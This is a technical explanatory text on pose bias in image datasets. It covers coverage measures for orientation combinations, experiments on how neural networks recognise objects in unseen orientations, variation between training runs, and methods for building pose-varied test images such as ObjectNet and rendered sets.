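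Pose bias also appears when nobody chooses how to frame a picture. For *HOT3D* (2024), people wore headsets with cameras while they handled household objects naturally. The recordings still show a different bias for each object, with bowls mostly upright and a birdhouse mostly upright and seen from the front. Fixed cameras add their own bias. In one collection of traffic images that *Attribute Descent* examined, one camera recorded only the fronts and rears of cars, and another recorded mainly their sides.

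A coverage figure applies only to the factors someone chose to vary, so even a data set built to correct pose bias can leave out a degree of freedom. He et al. generated 85,000 synthetic images from 3D models, covering eight horizontal directions, three camera heights and three distances, or 72 combinations per object. They kept every object upright and never rolled the camera, so the images can cover all 72 combinations without containing any deliberate in-plane rotation.

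### Checking combinations

A collection can include every category and every pose and still lack most category-pose pairs. Suppose it has 12 categories and four roll bins, which make 48 pairs. If knives and skateboards appear in all four bins and the other ten categories appear only upright, the collection contains 2 × 4 + 10 = 18 pairs, or 38%. Separate charts of category and roll would not reveal the missing pairs, because every category and every roll bin would be represented.

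*Predicting Camera Viewpoint Improves Cross-dataset Generalization for 3D Human Pose Estimation* (2020) describes such a gap in H36M, a widely used data set of recordings of people moving. People who lean over or lie down appear in it only from certain horizontal directions, because the participants tended to face the same way during those actions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a measure for this problem, combinatorial coverage, which it first developed for testing software. It is the share of all possible value combinations of t factors that appear at least once in the data. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) gives the example of four on-off settings. Four settings form six pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of values, so there are 24 combinations in total. The example test set contains 19 of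 them, so its two-way coverage (t = 2) is 79%.

The same calculation works for pose. For one object class, mugs, dividing yaw into eight bins of 45°, pitch into five bins of 36° (from −90° to 90°) and roll into four bins of 90° gives 8 × 5 × 4 = 160 cells. The table shows invented counts for the 40 cells in which roll is within 45° of upright. Column headings give the middle of each pitch bin, and at a yaw of 0° the printed side faces the camera.

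| Yaw | Pitch −72° | Pitch −36° | Pitch 0° | Pitch 36° | Pitch 72° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20 | 60 | 3,000 | 150 | 50 |
| 45° | 0 | 0 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 135° | 0 | 0 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 225° | 0 | 0 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | 0 | 1,100 | 0 | 0 |
| 315° | 0 | 0 | 1,100 | 0 | 0 |

The other three roll bins have 40 cells each. In this invented collection, each of these bins has images only in the cell at yaw 0° and pitch 0°. There are 60 images of mugs on their left side, 10 of mugs upside down and 50 of mugs on their right side. The whole collection has 10,000 images.

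Looked at one factor at a time, the collection seems complete. Every yaw bin has at least 500 images, the smallest pitch bin has 20 and the smallest roll bin has 10. But the coverage falls as the number of factors rises:

| Factors checked together | Combinations present | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 17 of 17 | 100% |
| Yaw and pitch | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Yaw and roll | 11 of 32 | 34% |
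| Pitch and roll | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| All pairs | 31 of 92 | 34% |
| All three | 15 of 160 | 9% |

Complete two-way coverage can still leave 120 of the grid's 160 cells empty, because 40 well-chosen cells include all 92 pairs. Kuhn and colleagues justify checking small combinations of parameters by citing studies in which one or two parameters caused most software failures. Those studies looked at conventional software, and a neural network's errors may not have equally simple causes.

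The cells also differ in size. Under the uniform measure on rotations, a cell in the middle pitch bin holds 0.97% of all orientations and a cell in an outermost bin 0.30%, so the 15 filled cells hold about 12.8% of orientations instead of 9%. Filling some of the empty cells would add little, because views in different cells can differ only by an in-plane rotation. For example, a mug at yaw 90° that rolls a quarter turn and a mug at yaw 0° that tips forward can both point their mouths at the camera.

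### Comparing coverage with the intended use

These percentages treat every combination as equally relevant, but a camera that sees only upright mugs doesn't need the other 152 cells. For comparisons between two sets of data, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, use a measure called set difference combinatorial coverage:

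difference = combinations in use that are absent from training / combinations in use

For a robot that meets mugs in all 160 cells, 61 of the 92 pairs are absent from the invented collection, so the difference is 66%. For a camera that sees upright mugs from every side, only 17 pairs occur in use, and all of them are in the training data, so the difference is zero.

To test the idea, Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and measured its accuracy on digits turned by 15° to 90°. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how dark the image was, and which of 25 regions it fell into when a second network compressed it to a point on a plane. At 45°, accuracy was 49% on images whose pairs of factor values all appeared in the training data, and 18% on images with at least one new pair. At 90°, the figures were 21% and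 9%.

Images with missing pairs were therefore harder for the network. But at 90° the measure classed 6,848 of the 10,000 images as covered, and the network got 79% of those wrong. The four factors did not include rotation, which was what had changed. Only one of them, compressed regions, depended on rotation, and when the researchers left it out, coverage no longer correlated with error.

The direction of the comparison matters too. An audit needs the share of pairs in the rotated images that were absent from training. In this experiment, that share stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy on all images fell from 95% at 15° to 17% at 90°, so it was almost no help in predicting the fall. The correlation that Cody and colleagues report is with the opposite quantity, the share of training pairs absent from the rotated images, which rose from 4% to 28%. A low difference is reassuring only if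 the listed factors include the ones that affect the model.

Developers can still use the missing combinations to decide which images to collect for retraining, as Kuhn suggests in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*. They can also use them to choose test images. However, *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) notes that a set chosen to include every combination is not representative, because it gives rare and common conditions similar weight. Accuracy on such a set does not estimate accuracy in use.

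### Ranking the gaps

With 145 empty cells for one class of object, a developer has to decide which to deal with first. A reasonable order comes from multiplying how often a pose occurs in use by what an error costs. The chance of an error is unknown until someone tests the model, so this calculation assumes that the model always fails in the gap, which gives an upper limit. With invented figures for the dishwashing robot:

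| Gap | Occurrences per 1,000 items | Cost of one error | Upper limit per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug upside down | 200 | €0.10 in lost time | €20 |
| Glass with its mouth toward the camera | 50 | €4 in breakage | €200 |
| Knife with its point toward a worker | 1 | €5,000 for an injury | €5,000 |

The rarest gap comes first here because each of its errors costs much more. If an error could kill someone, putting a price on it may be the wrong approach, and the developer should instead set a maximum acceptable error rate. Accidental viewpoints need separate treatment because more training images cannot supply information missing from the camera's view, though a second camera might.

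Estimates of how often a rare pose occurs should account for clustering. Waymo described the arrangement of vehicles in the Phoenix collisions as exceptionally rare, yet two of its cars encountered the same tow truck within minutes of each other. An average over all the miles a fleet drives does not show such clusters. Vehicles that run the same software also share its gaps, so one unusual object can cause several failures before anyone has time to respond.

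## Predicting which unseen poses a model will recognise

A model fails on a pose missing from its training data when nothing it learned from other poses or other objects carries over to that pose. Experiments with deliberately incomplete training sets show that networks usually cope with small turns away from a training pose. Networks can also learn to handle in-plane rotations of one object from images of other objects, but this works much less well for most out-of-plane rotations. A developer can use these findings to rank untested poses by risk, but not to calculate an error rate for any of them.

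### Familiar categories in unfamiliar combinations

In the mildest kind of gap, the training data includes a category and a viewpoint but never shows them together. *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020) studied such gaps in convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family of image networks that includes Inception-v3 and ResNet. It arranged each data set as a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. One grid held photographs of six categories of toy vehicle on a turntable, taken from six horizontal directions. Another held rendered street scenes with five car models and five ranges of azimuth, each 18° wide. The networks had to name both the category and the viewpoint.

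The researchers held out one cell in every row and every column, so that no category or viewpoint was completely missing. This removed 6 of the 36 toy-vehicle cells and 5 of the 25 car cells. They then trained networks on different numbers of the remaining cells but kept the total number of images the same (3,400 for the cars). A network trained on 10 car cells therefore got 340 images per cell, and one trained on all 20 got 170.

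Spreading the same number of images over more cells substantially raised accuracy on the held-out cells. It slightly lowered accuracy on new images from the training cells, because each category now varied more. When the number of photographs is fixed, this favours photographing missing combinations over adding to well-covered ones. Doing so may slightly lower the ordinary test score, so a developer who looks only at that score would reject the better training set.

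More cells might help merely because they bring the training viewpoints closer to the held-out ones. To check this, Madan and colleagues started with the cells nearest in angle to the held-out ones, then added cells farther and farther away. Accuracy still rose on the held-out cells, and also on views of the cars between side and back, which no training image had shown. But only the camera's direction changed in the vehicle images, so the experiment doesn't show how the networks would handle an overturned car.

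### Selectivity and invariance

Network design also mattered. Madan and colleagues compared two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, with a single network that shared all but its last few layers between the two tasks. The shared network did as well or slightly better on the training cells, but the separate networks did much better on the held-out cells, even with one-eighth as many neurons as a widened shared network.

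To explain the difference, the researchers measured the responses of individual neurons, the units of the network that each output a number for every image. They averaged each neuron's output over the images in each grid cell and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. The table gives invented values for two neurons and three car models.

| Car | Neuron A: front | Neuron A: diagonal | Neuron A: side | Neuron B: front | Neuron B: diagonal | Neuron B: side |
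|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Thunderbird | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Mitsubishi Lancer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Third model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Both neurons respond most to the Thunderbird, which is their preferred category. Selectivity measures how much stronger that response is than the response to other cars:

selectivity = (mean for the preferred category − mean for the others) / (sum of the two means)

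Neuron A averages 0.9 for the Thunderbird and 0.1 for the other cars, so its selectivity is 0.8/1.0 = 0.8. Neuron B averages 0.6 and 0.067, which also gives 0.8. The difference between them lies in their invariance to viewpoint:

invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest response to the preferred category)

This is 1 − (1.0 − 0.7) = 0.7 for neuron A and 1 − (1.0 − 0.0) = 0 for neuron B. If the training images never showed a Thunderbird from the side, only neuron A would still give the later layers evidence for the right label. The study combines the scores by taking the square root of their product, which gives 0.75 for neuron A and 0 for neuron B.

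The median of this combined score rose as the researchers filled more cells. It was also higher in the separate networks, plausibly because a shared layer has to retain viewpoint information for one task, while the other task needs neurons whose responses don't change with viewpoint. The evidence is correlational, as Madan and colleagues acknowledge. It also concerns single neurons, and groups of neurons might achieve the same result in other ways. The scores can't be used to forecast recognition of a missing pose, because computing a neuron's invariance over that pose requires images of it.

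### Measuring how far a new pose is from the training poses

A developer who has no images of the missing poses can still calculate how they relate to the poses in the training set. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2025, first version 2021), Cooper, Harari and colleagues tested how well such calculations predict accuracy. They trained networks to tell apart 50 objects of one kind, either aeroplanes, cars, or angular figures like those Shepard and Metzler used in 1971 to study how people mentally rotate shapes.

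Between 10 and 40 of the 50 objects were "fully seen", meaning the training images showed them in every orientation. The rest appeared only in a narrow band of orientations. In one version, the band included a full turn about one axis but at most about 6° either way about the second and 14° either way about the third. Under the uniform measure on rotations, this is about 0.8% of all orientations, roughly the same share as in the earlier example of nearly upright cars. Every training set had 200,000 images, 4,000 per object. The researchers then tested the narrow-band objects in all the other orientations, where guessing would give 2% accuracy.

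Accuracy was well above 2% in some regions of the orientation range and at or below 2% in others. Cooper and colleagues describe the pattern with three predictors.

The small-angle predictor is A = 1 − φ/180°, where φ is the angle of the rotation that takes the object from a training pose to the new one. This angle always exists because a single rotation about one axis can take an object from any orientation to any other. If there are many training poses, φ is measured from the one that gives the highest A.

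The in-plane predictor, E = |cos ω|, depends on the axis of the rotation instead of its size. Here ω is the angle between that axis and the camera's line of sight, and the calculation again uses the training pose that gives the highest value. E is 1 for a pure in-plane rotation and 0 when the axis is perpendicular to the line of sight.

The silhouette predictor accounts for views that share an outline, such as an aeroplane seen from above and from below. It repeats both calculations after rotating every training pose by a half turn that roughly preserves the outline.

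The table applies A and E to a mug whose only training pose is upright with its printed side toward the camera.

| New pose | φ | Small-angle predictor A | In-plane predictor E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolled 30° sideways | 30° | 0.83 | 1 |
| Rolled upside down, printed side still in view | 180° | 0 | 1 |
| Tipped 10° toward the camera | 10° | 0.94 | 0 |
| Tipped until its mouth faces the camera | 90° | 0.5 | 0 |

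Neither predictor is enough alone. The upside-down mug is rotated as far as possible from its training pose, but every visible part of it appeared in the training image. The slightly tipped mug has an E of 0, although it looks almost the same as in the training image. Only the mug with its mouth toward the camera scores poorly on both predictors.

### How well the predictors worked

To combine the predictors, the study passes each value x through an S-shaped curve,

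1 / (1 + e^(b(a − x^c)))

and adds the results. There are four curves, because the silhouette predictor consists of two values, and each curve has its own a, b and c. With a = 0.8, b = 20 and c = 1, for example, a pose 9° from the nearest training pose (A = 0.95) contributes 0.95, and a pose 45° away (A = 0.75) contributes 0.27. The curve thus allows recognition to stay good over small angles and then fall quickly.

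A program adjusted the 12 numbers to maximise the correlation between the combined prediction and the measured accuracy in each small region of the orientation range. The correlation exceeded 0.8 in every condition tested, even when the fully seen objects were aeroplanes and the narrow-band objects were angular figures. Random predictions had a very low correlation with the measured accuracy.

This is good evidence that the accuracy has a geometric pattern, but weaker evidence that a developer could forecast it for a new network. The program maximised the same correlation that Cooper and colleagues report, so 0.8 describes a fit to accuracies already measured. Correlation also ignores the overall level of accuracy. For example, predictions of 10%, 20% and 30% correlate perfectly with actual accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90%. A developer can therefore use the predictors to help choose which poses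 to test first, but not to establish that a pose is safe to leave untested.

The best predictor depended on the objects' shape. The in-plane predictor worked better for aeroplanes and cars, and the small-angle predictor worked better for the angular figures. The silhouette predictor added little except in special cases, such as when networks that had seen the narrow-band aeroplanes only from the front also recognised them from the back. Similarly, *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* describes neurons in one macaque face-processing area that respond alike to left and right profiles, and comparable responses in the later layers of CNNs.

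### Why in-plane rotations gain more

As the number of fully seen objects rose from 10 to 40, accuracy on unseen orientations of the other objects also rose, mostly for in-plane rotations of their training poses. Cooper and colleagues suggest that shared features explain this. For example, a neuron might learn to respond to a tailfin at any angle in the image because the fully seen aeroplanes show tailfins at every angle. It would then also respond to a similar tailfin on an aeroplane seen only in a narrow band of orientations, even at angles where that aeroplane never appeared in training.

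Measurements of the neurons fit this account. For each pair of orientation regions, the researchers scored how similar a neuron's responses were, counting only neurons that responded strongly in both. The scores for narrow-band objects were usually within about 0.1 of those for fully seen objects. Scores against the training poses were high for the unseen poses that the network recognised and lower for those it did not.

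It is still unclear why the same process works so poorly for most out-of-plane rotations. The views contain enough information to tell the objects apart, since the networks recognised fully seen objects in those orientations almost perfectly. Cooper and colleagues speculate that the cause is self-occlusion, where an object's own surfaces hide other parts of it. When an aeroplane turns over in depth, the features that the network associated with it can disappear from view, and the network has not learned to link the newly visible underside to the aeroplane's label.

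Self-occlusion can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel (2023) trained networks to tell apart up to 10,000 computer-generated paperclips, bent wires that hide very little of themselves. All the training views came from rotation about one axis, yaw. The networks learned to recognise new yaw angles but failed when the paperclips rotated about a different axis. Rotation in depth may also be difficult because it changes the object's geometry in the image, where a wire tilted toward the camera looks shorter and the angles between its segments change.

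The paperclip results also show that the in-plane predictor has limits. No paperclip had rotated in the image plane during training, and some of the networks handled in-plane rotation slightly worse than pitch. Networks therefore need to learn in-plane rotation from objects that appear in many in-plane orientations. If every object in a developer's collection stands upright, a high E is a poor guide to whether the network will recognise an upside-down mug.

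### What animals' errors suggest about the mechanism

Psychologists and neuroscientists asked a similar question about animals long before these experiments. A brain could build a complete 3D model of each object and rotate it to match what the eyes see. It should then recognise the object from every side after a few views. Or it could store separate views and compare new images with them, so that recognition gets worse as the object turns away from a stored view.

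Logothetis and Pauls reported evidence for stored views in primates in 1995. As Cooper and colleagues summarise this line of work, people and other mammals recognise objects more accurately in some unfamiliar orientations than in others, which a complete 3D model would not lead one to expect. Poggio and Edelman had described a network in 1990 that works from stored views. It uses radial basis functions, which turn the distance d between a new image and a stored view into a response that is strongest at zero distance:

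response = e^(−d²/2σ²)

Here σ sets how quickly the response fades as d grows. Suppose the network stores views at −15° and 15° of yaw, adds their responses, and has a σ of 20°. (Measuring d as an angle is a simplification, since the network actually compares images.) At 0° each stored view contributes 0.75, for a total of 1.51. At 30° the nearer view contributes 0.75 and the farther one 0.08, for a total of 0.83. Both test views are 15° from the nearest stored view, but the total is higher at 0° because both stored views are that close.

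Siddiqui and colleagues found this advantage in modern networks. Networks trained on views at −15° and 15° recognised paperclips better at 0° than at 30°. Adding more views between −30° and 30° did not improve recognition outside that range, but spreading views around the full circle did. A developer with 12 photographs to take should therefore take them from all around the object rather than only from the front.

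However, modern networks do more than match an image to the nearest training view. With one or two training views, they behaved as if this was all they did, but with three or more evenly spaced views, they recognised angles in between that were too far from any training view for simple matching. They also did better when trained on more paperclips, with the same number of views of each. This suggests they learn something about how the appearance of paperclips in general changes with rotation. Their failure on new axes shows that they still don't build a full 3D model.

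The paperclip and chair results, which come from the same study, and the Cooper results are all for telling individual objects apart. Telling 50 aeroplanes apart depends on details that a network may not need to label them all "aeroplane". The Cooper experiments also used three kinds of object, centred in the image under fixed lighting, whereas clutter and poor light make recognition harder in photographs. The networks were also small. A product is therefore more likely to show effects in the same direction than to match the accuracy figures.

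### From common categories to rare ones

Real datasets often contain many varied images of a few categories and only a handful of each of the others. A developer might hope that a network trained on 5,000 mugs in all orientations would learn that orientation doesn't affect the label, and then apply this to a gravy boat it has seen in only five photographs.

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this with handwritten Japanese characters, each turned to a random angle. The largest of the 49 classes had 4,828 training images and the smallest had 5. To measure invariance, they turned test images to new angles and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's label probabilities before and after. This is zero if the probabilities stay the same. With two labels, a change from 90% and 10% to 50% each gives 0.37.

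The probabilities changed more for small classes than for large ones. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 random assignments of sizes to classes, so the cause was not that the rare characters happened to be the difficult ones. The trend also remained when every class had the same number of original characters and the larger classes only had more rotated copies of them, so the number of originals was not the only cause.

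Showing the network the rare classes more often late in training, a common remedy for imbalance, reduced the difference but did not remove it. This method repeats the same few images without adding new angles. The training set therefore needs images of the gravy boat itself in varied orientations.

In a harder version of the problem, some categories never appear rotated in training. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, trained networks to recognise people's faces, using altered images for some people and only ordinary images for the rest. Robustness to blur carried over noticeably to people without blurred training images. With rotation, accuracy for people without rotated training images rose by only a few percent, even with many rotated faces in training. The researchers think this is because rotation moves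 parts of an image over long distances, while blur changes it locally.

This seems to conflict with the Cooper experiments, in which in-plane rotation did carry over. The studies differ in their objects, networks and range of angles, so comparing them does not isolate the cause. The difference might depend partly on how densely the training images sample the rotation. The face study used turns of 90° or 180°, whereas the fully seen objects in the Cooper study appeared at angles throughout the full range.

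Perin and Deny (2024) found in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* that the spacing of training angles made a large difference. They rotated handwritten digits to evenly spaced angles and trained networks on all the images except the upright ones of one digit, such as 5. With eight angles, the nearest training images of a 5 were 45° from upright. Three types of network did well on ordinary test images but much worse on the missing upright 5s, although they had seen the other nine digits upright. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. With enough angles, however, the networks recognised the missing images.

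Perin and Deny explain this by treating a very wide network as a kernel machine, a method that predicts the label of a new image from its similarity to each training image. Whether the network labels a missing view correctly then depends on how far apart the classes are and how close together the views of one class are. For example, it will label an unseen upright 5 correctly if that image is more similar to a 5 turned by 10° than to any 3, but will mislabel it if the nearest 5 in the training data is 45° away and an upright 3 looks more like it. The method doesn't infer a general rule that rotation preserves labels from the nine other digits that keep theirs when rotated.

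The theory assumes infinitely wide networks, but its predictions matched the behaviour of ordinary networks on the rotated digits. Unlike A and E, it takes into account how much the object resembles other categories. A 30° gap may be harmless for a mug in a collection without similar objects, but serious if the collection also contains measuring jugs.

### Which wrong label

We can know that a pose is risky without knowing which label the model will output. In the Alcorn study, the wrong answers included almost every ImageNet label.

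Some wrong labels follow from the training data. In experiments by Zaidi and colleagues, networks were trained on altered images of some categories and only ordinary images of the rest. The networks usually confused altered images of the remaining categories with one of the categories they had seen altered. When only a few categories had altered training images, the networks appeared to use the alteration as a clue to the label. Similarly, if mainly knives and skateboards appear at a slant in the training images, a network could label a slanted spatula "knife". A developer can look for such risks by listing which categories dominate each unusual pose in the training images.

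The harm a recognition error may do depends on which objects the model confuses. A sorting robot that mistakes an overturned mug for a bowl may only put it on the wrong shelf, but one that mistakes a knife for a spoon may hand it to someone blade first. The geometric predictors don't distinguish between these errors, which makes the harm harder to estimate.

### Differences between training runs

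Two networks with the same design and training data can fail on different images. Training starts from random parameter values and presents the images in random order, both set by a number called the random seed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only this seed. Their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images was nearly identical, at 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

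They then tested the networks on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in deliberately varied settings and arrangements. Average accuracy fell to 25.9% and again varied little between networks (0.2 points). But on average, two networks gave different labels for 50.9% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 16.0% of the ImageNet images. The labels for many individual images were therefore unpredictable from one training run to the next, even though the overall score was predictable.

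Most of this increase comes from the higher error rate, which was about three times as high on ObjectNet as on ImageNet. Dividing the disagreement rate by the error rate gives 0.66 for ImageNet (16.0/24.1) and 0.69 for ObjectNet (50.9/74.1), so the errors depended on the seed about as much on both datasets. The answers on ObjectNet were not random either. Two networks agreed on 49.1% of the images, but both can have been right on at most about 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong label for at least 23%.

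For some changes, even a network's average accuracy is hard to predict. On heavily pixelated ImageNet pictures, the 50 networks averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so a typical batch of such networks would range from about 15% to 25%. The network with the best ordinary score is not reliably the best on unusual images. The rank correlation between ordinary and ObjectNet scores was only 0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.47). A larger network trained on far more data did better on ObjectNet, but two versions of it still disagreed on 25.3% of the images.

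These figures don't show how much accuracy on a particular orientation varies between runs, because ObjectNet varies other things besides pose, and pixelation has nothing to do with pose. But they do show that a test result applies only to the network tested, not to others trained the same way. If a developer approves a mug-sorting robot for 30 poses because its network passed a test on each, and then retrains the network with the same code and data, the developer has to repeat the tests on the new network.

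## Building test images in which pose varies

A developer who knows which poses are missing needs correctly labeled images of objects in those poses, with as little else changed as possible. Photographs are realistic but allow only rough control over pose. A renderer allows exact control, but the model may fail because the image looks artificial rather than because of the pose. Several other methods fall between these two in realism and control. The choice depends mostly on whether the test should estimate accuracy in use or identify what causes the errors.

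### Photographing objects to order

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had 5,982 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, photograph household objects in their own homes. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which also have ImageNet labels. It has no training images, and its licence forbids using it to adjust a model's parameters.

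Each worker picked an object they owned from a list of ten. Their phone then showed a box with two labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and an animation turned the box from its usual position to the required one. The worker turned the object to match and lined it up with the box on the camera screen. For each photograph, a program randomly chose one of 50 rotations, one of four rooms and one of three camera angles (from above, from the side and at 45°). Workers saw no example pictures, because these might have led them to pick similar-looking objects.

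These settings make 600 combinations, and the average category has about 160 images, so a typical category covers at most 27% of the combinations. Choosing the settings at random is still useful because it largely prevents a particular room or rotation from being associated with a particular category.

The rotation recorded for each image is the one the program specified. Workers came within about 20° of it, and Barbu and colleagues expect the real rotations to be less evenly spread than the recorded ones, because some objects are harder to turn than others. A developer who wants to report accuracy by angle should therefore measure the pose in the finished photographs. Hands also appear more often with some categories, because some workers held their objects and others propped them up.

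Workers earned about $10 an hour and took about 1.5 minutes per photograph, so each photograph cost about 25 cents. But Barbu and colleagues discarded about 48% of the 95,824 photographs they received. The most common fault, in 23% of them, was that a worker without the right object had photographed a picture of one on a screen. Wages therefore came to roughly $24,000, or 48 cents per usable image, before the cost of writing the software and checking every image by hand. At that price, commissioning photographs is a good way to estimate accuracy in use, provided the objects are safe, easy to find and small enough for a worker to turn over, which excludes objects such as buses.

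### How much of the ObjectNet drop is due to pose

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). All six scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 categories. To find the cause, they examined one network, ResNet-152. Its accuracy was about 20 points higher at the best rotation than at the worst. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms and about 15 points for camera angles.

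Those differences are probably overstated. The researchers ranked the settings separately for each category and then averaged the ranked results, which produces a gap even when a setting has no effect. A category with 164 images has about 55 for each camera angle. If the true accuracy at all three angles were 29%, ResNet-152's overall score, the best and worst would still differ by about 10 points on average. For the four rooms, chance alone gives about 14 points, nearly the whole reported difference. The rotations have only about three images each per category, so their ranking is even less reliable.

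Barbu and colleagues also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some ObjectNet images, making a one-time exception to their own licence. Accuracy on the shared categories rose from 29% to 45% with 16 images per category, but only to 50% with 64. A few images per category usually help much more on other data sets, so they take this as evidence that the difficulty lies in the varied poses and settings. But clutter and wrong labels could also have limited the gain, since retraining doesn't remove them.

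Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that clutter explains part of the drop. The networks had learned from pictures that mostly show one object, whereas many ObjectNet photographs show a whole corner of a room. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the shared categories and gave the networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the published scores. It was 20 to 30 points higher than the scores he got by running the full images through his own code, which were lower than the published ones. The gain was very large in some categories, such as bananas, where accuracy rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

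Borji also found mislabelled images, hands covering objects, and categories that are hard to tell apart, such as bath towels and dishrags. He gave examples but did not count them, so their effect on scores is unknown. Even so, he estimated that a gap of at least 15 points would remain if boxes added 30 points to the best published scores. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, again concluded that ObjectNet was a hard test for the networks of the time.

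The way images are usually prepared adds another problem. Software for ImageNet classifiers typically shrinks a picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels and keeps the central square of 224 by 224 pixels. This discards 57% of the area of a tall 9:16 phone photograph. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave ResNet-50 a choice of 36 crops of each ObjectNet image and counted the image as correct if any crop produced the right label. Accuracy rose from 36% to 70%. The 70% is an upper limit, because 36 random guesses among 113 labels would score 32% by their calculation. Crops from the centre scored up to 23 points higher than crops from the edges, so a network could improve its ObjectNet score partly by zooming in on the middle of the picture.

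More recent models have closed the gap. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a model trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs and then on 22 million videos. It scored 88.2% on the 113 ObjectNet categories shared with ImageNet and 79.0% on all 313 ObjectNet categories. Its ImageNet score was 85.4%, though that test is harder because the model must choose among 1,000 labels. SigLIP 2, its closest rival in that comparison, scored 88.0% and 78.1% on the two ObjectNet tests.

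ObjectNet mixes ordinary and unusual poses and also varies the room and the object, so a score of 88% does not measure accuracy on unusual poses alone. A high score is encouraging, but a model that recognizes most of the images could still fail on one kind of object lying face down.

### Turntables and people walking around objects

A turntable gives exact and repeatable angles. Madan and colleagues studied unfamiliar combinations of category and viewpoint using toy vehicles from iLab-2M, a set of two million turntable photographs. It shows each toy in 30 views, from five heights in each horizontal direction. Once the equipment is ready, each further image takes very little work. The method suits parts and packaged goods that fit on the table. However, a toy tank is a poor substitute for a real one, and an object that always stands on the turntable never shows its underside.

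Filming an object while walking around it requires only a phone and works for things too large to lift. Workers filmed everyday objects this way for Common Objects in 3D, a collection intended for building 3D models. But these videos never show an object's underside, because it rests on the floor or a table. People also hold the phone roughly level, so the videos contain almost no in-plane rotation.

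Suppose someone films an object from every azimuth and from every elevation between 0° and 60°, keeping the phone within 10° of level. The film covers 2.4% of all orientations under the uniform measure on rotations. Rotating the finished frames to every angle raises coverage to 43%, although the background rotates too. Turning the object upside down, filming it again and rotating those frames as well raises coverage to 87%.

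Abbas and Deny compared accuracy on Common Objects in 3D and on the same ten categories in ImageNetV2, a set of ordinary photographs. On average, their networks scored only 5.2 points lower on Common Objects in 3D, a far smaller drop than on their own rendered images of tipped and overturned objects. Abbas and Deny suggest that the workers who filmed the objects may not have captured the most unusual views. A developer who tested only on walk-around videos like these could easily conclude that pose was a minor problem.

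### Sorting or editing photographs that already exist

A developer can collect existing photographs and sort them by what is unusual in them, such as the object's pose. OOD-CV does this for ten object categories, with separate groups for unusual pose, shape, texture, context and weather. The images are real and can include scenes that would be hard to stage, such as an overturned lorry.

The developer can't control what else appears in a photograph found on the web. An overturned lorry is often damaged and surrounded by police cars, so a classifier may fail because of the dents or succeed because of the surroundings. The photograph may also have been in the model's training data. This method is therefore best for confirming that a failure found in staged or rendered images also happens in the real world, as Alcorn and colleagues did with 150 internet photographs.

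Editing existing images takes even less work. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models by altering the pictures in existing question sets in 49 ways, including rotation, shearing and flipping. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, flipping pictures vertically hurt performance more than 39 of 42 other kinds of distortion at their strongest setting. A vertical flip also mirrors the image and any writing in it, so rotating the image 180 degrees would test orientation more cleanly. A developer can run such a test in an afternoon. A model that fails it probably has a problem with pose, but passing is only weak evidence that a model can handle out-of-plane rotation.

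### Rendering and reconstructing objects

A renderer can change one factor and keep everything else the same. Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, used one to make the Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset, which has 272,000 images. It shows 92 object models in the same kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting. Five subsets each vary one factor:

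- The object turns about its vertical axis in steps of 15°.
- The camera circles the object in steps of 30°.
- The camera rises from the front to directly overhead in steps of 5°.
- The object shrinks to a fifth of its starting size.
- One of three other objects passes in front of it.

The first subset alone needs 92 × 27 × 24 = 59,616 images, which would take a very long time to photograph. But no image shows an object lying on its side or seen from below, so the dataset can't be used to test recognition of fallen objects.

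Getting good 3D models is the main difficulty. Ruiz and colleagues found 99 candidates in their software's library and rejected seven for poor quality or the wrong size. Developers can also load their own models into 3DB, a software framework, or use PUG, a family of ready-made image sets from Unreal Engine, a program for building video games.

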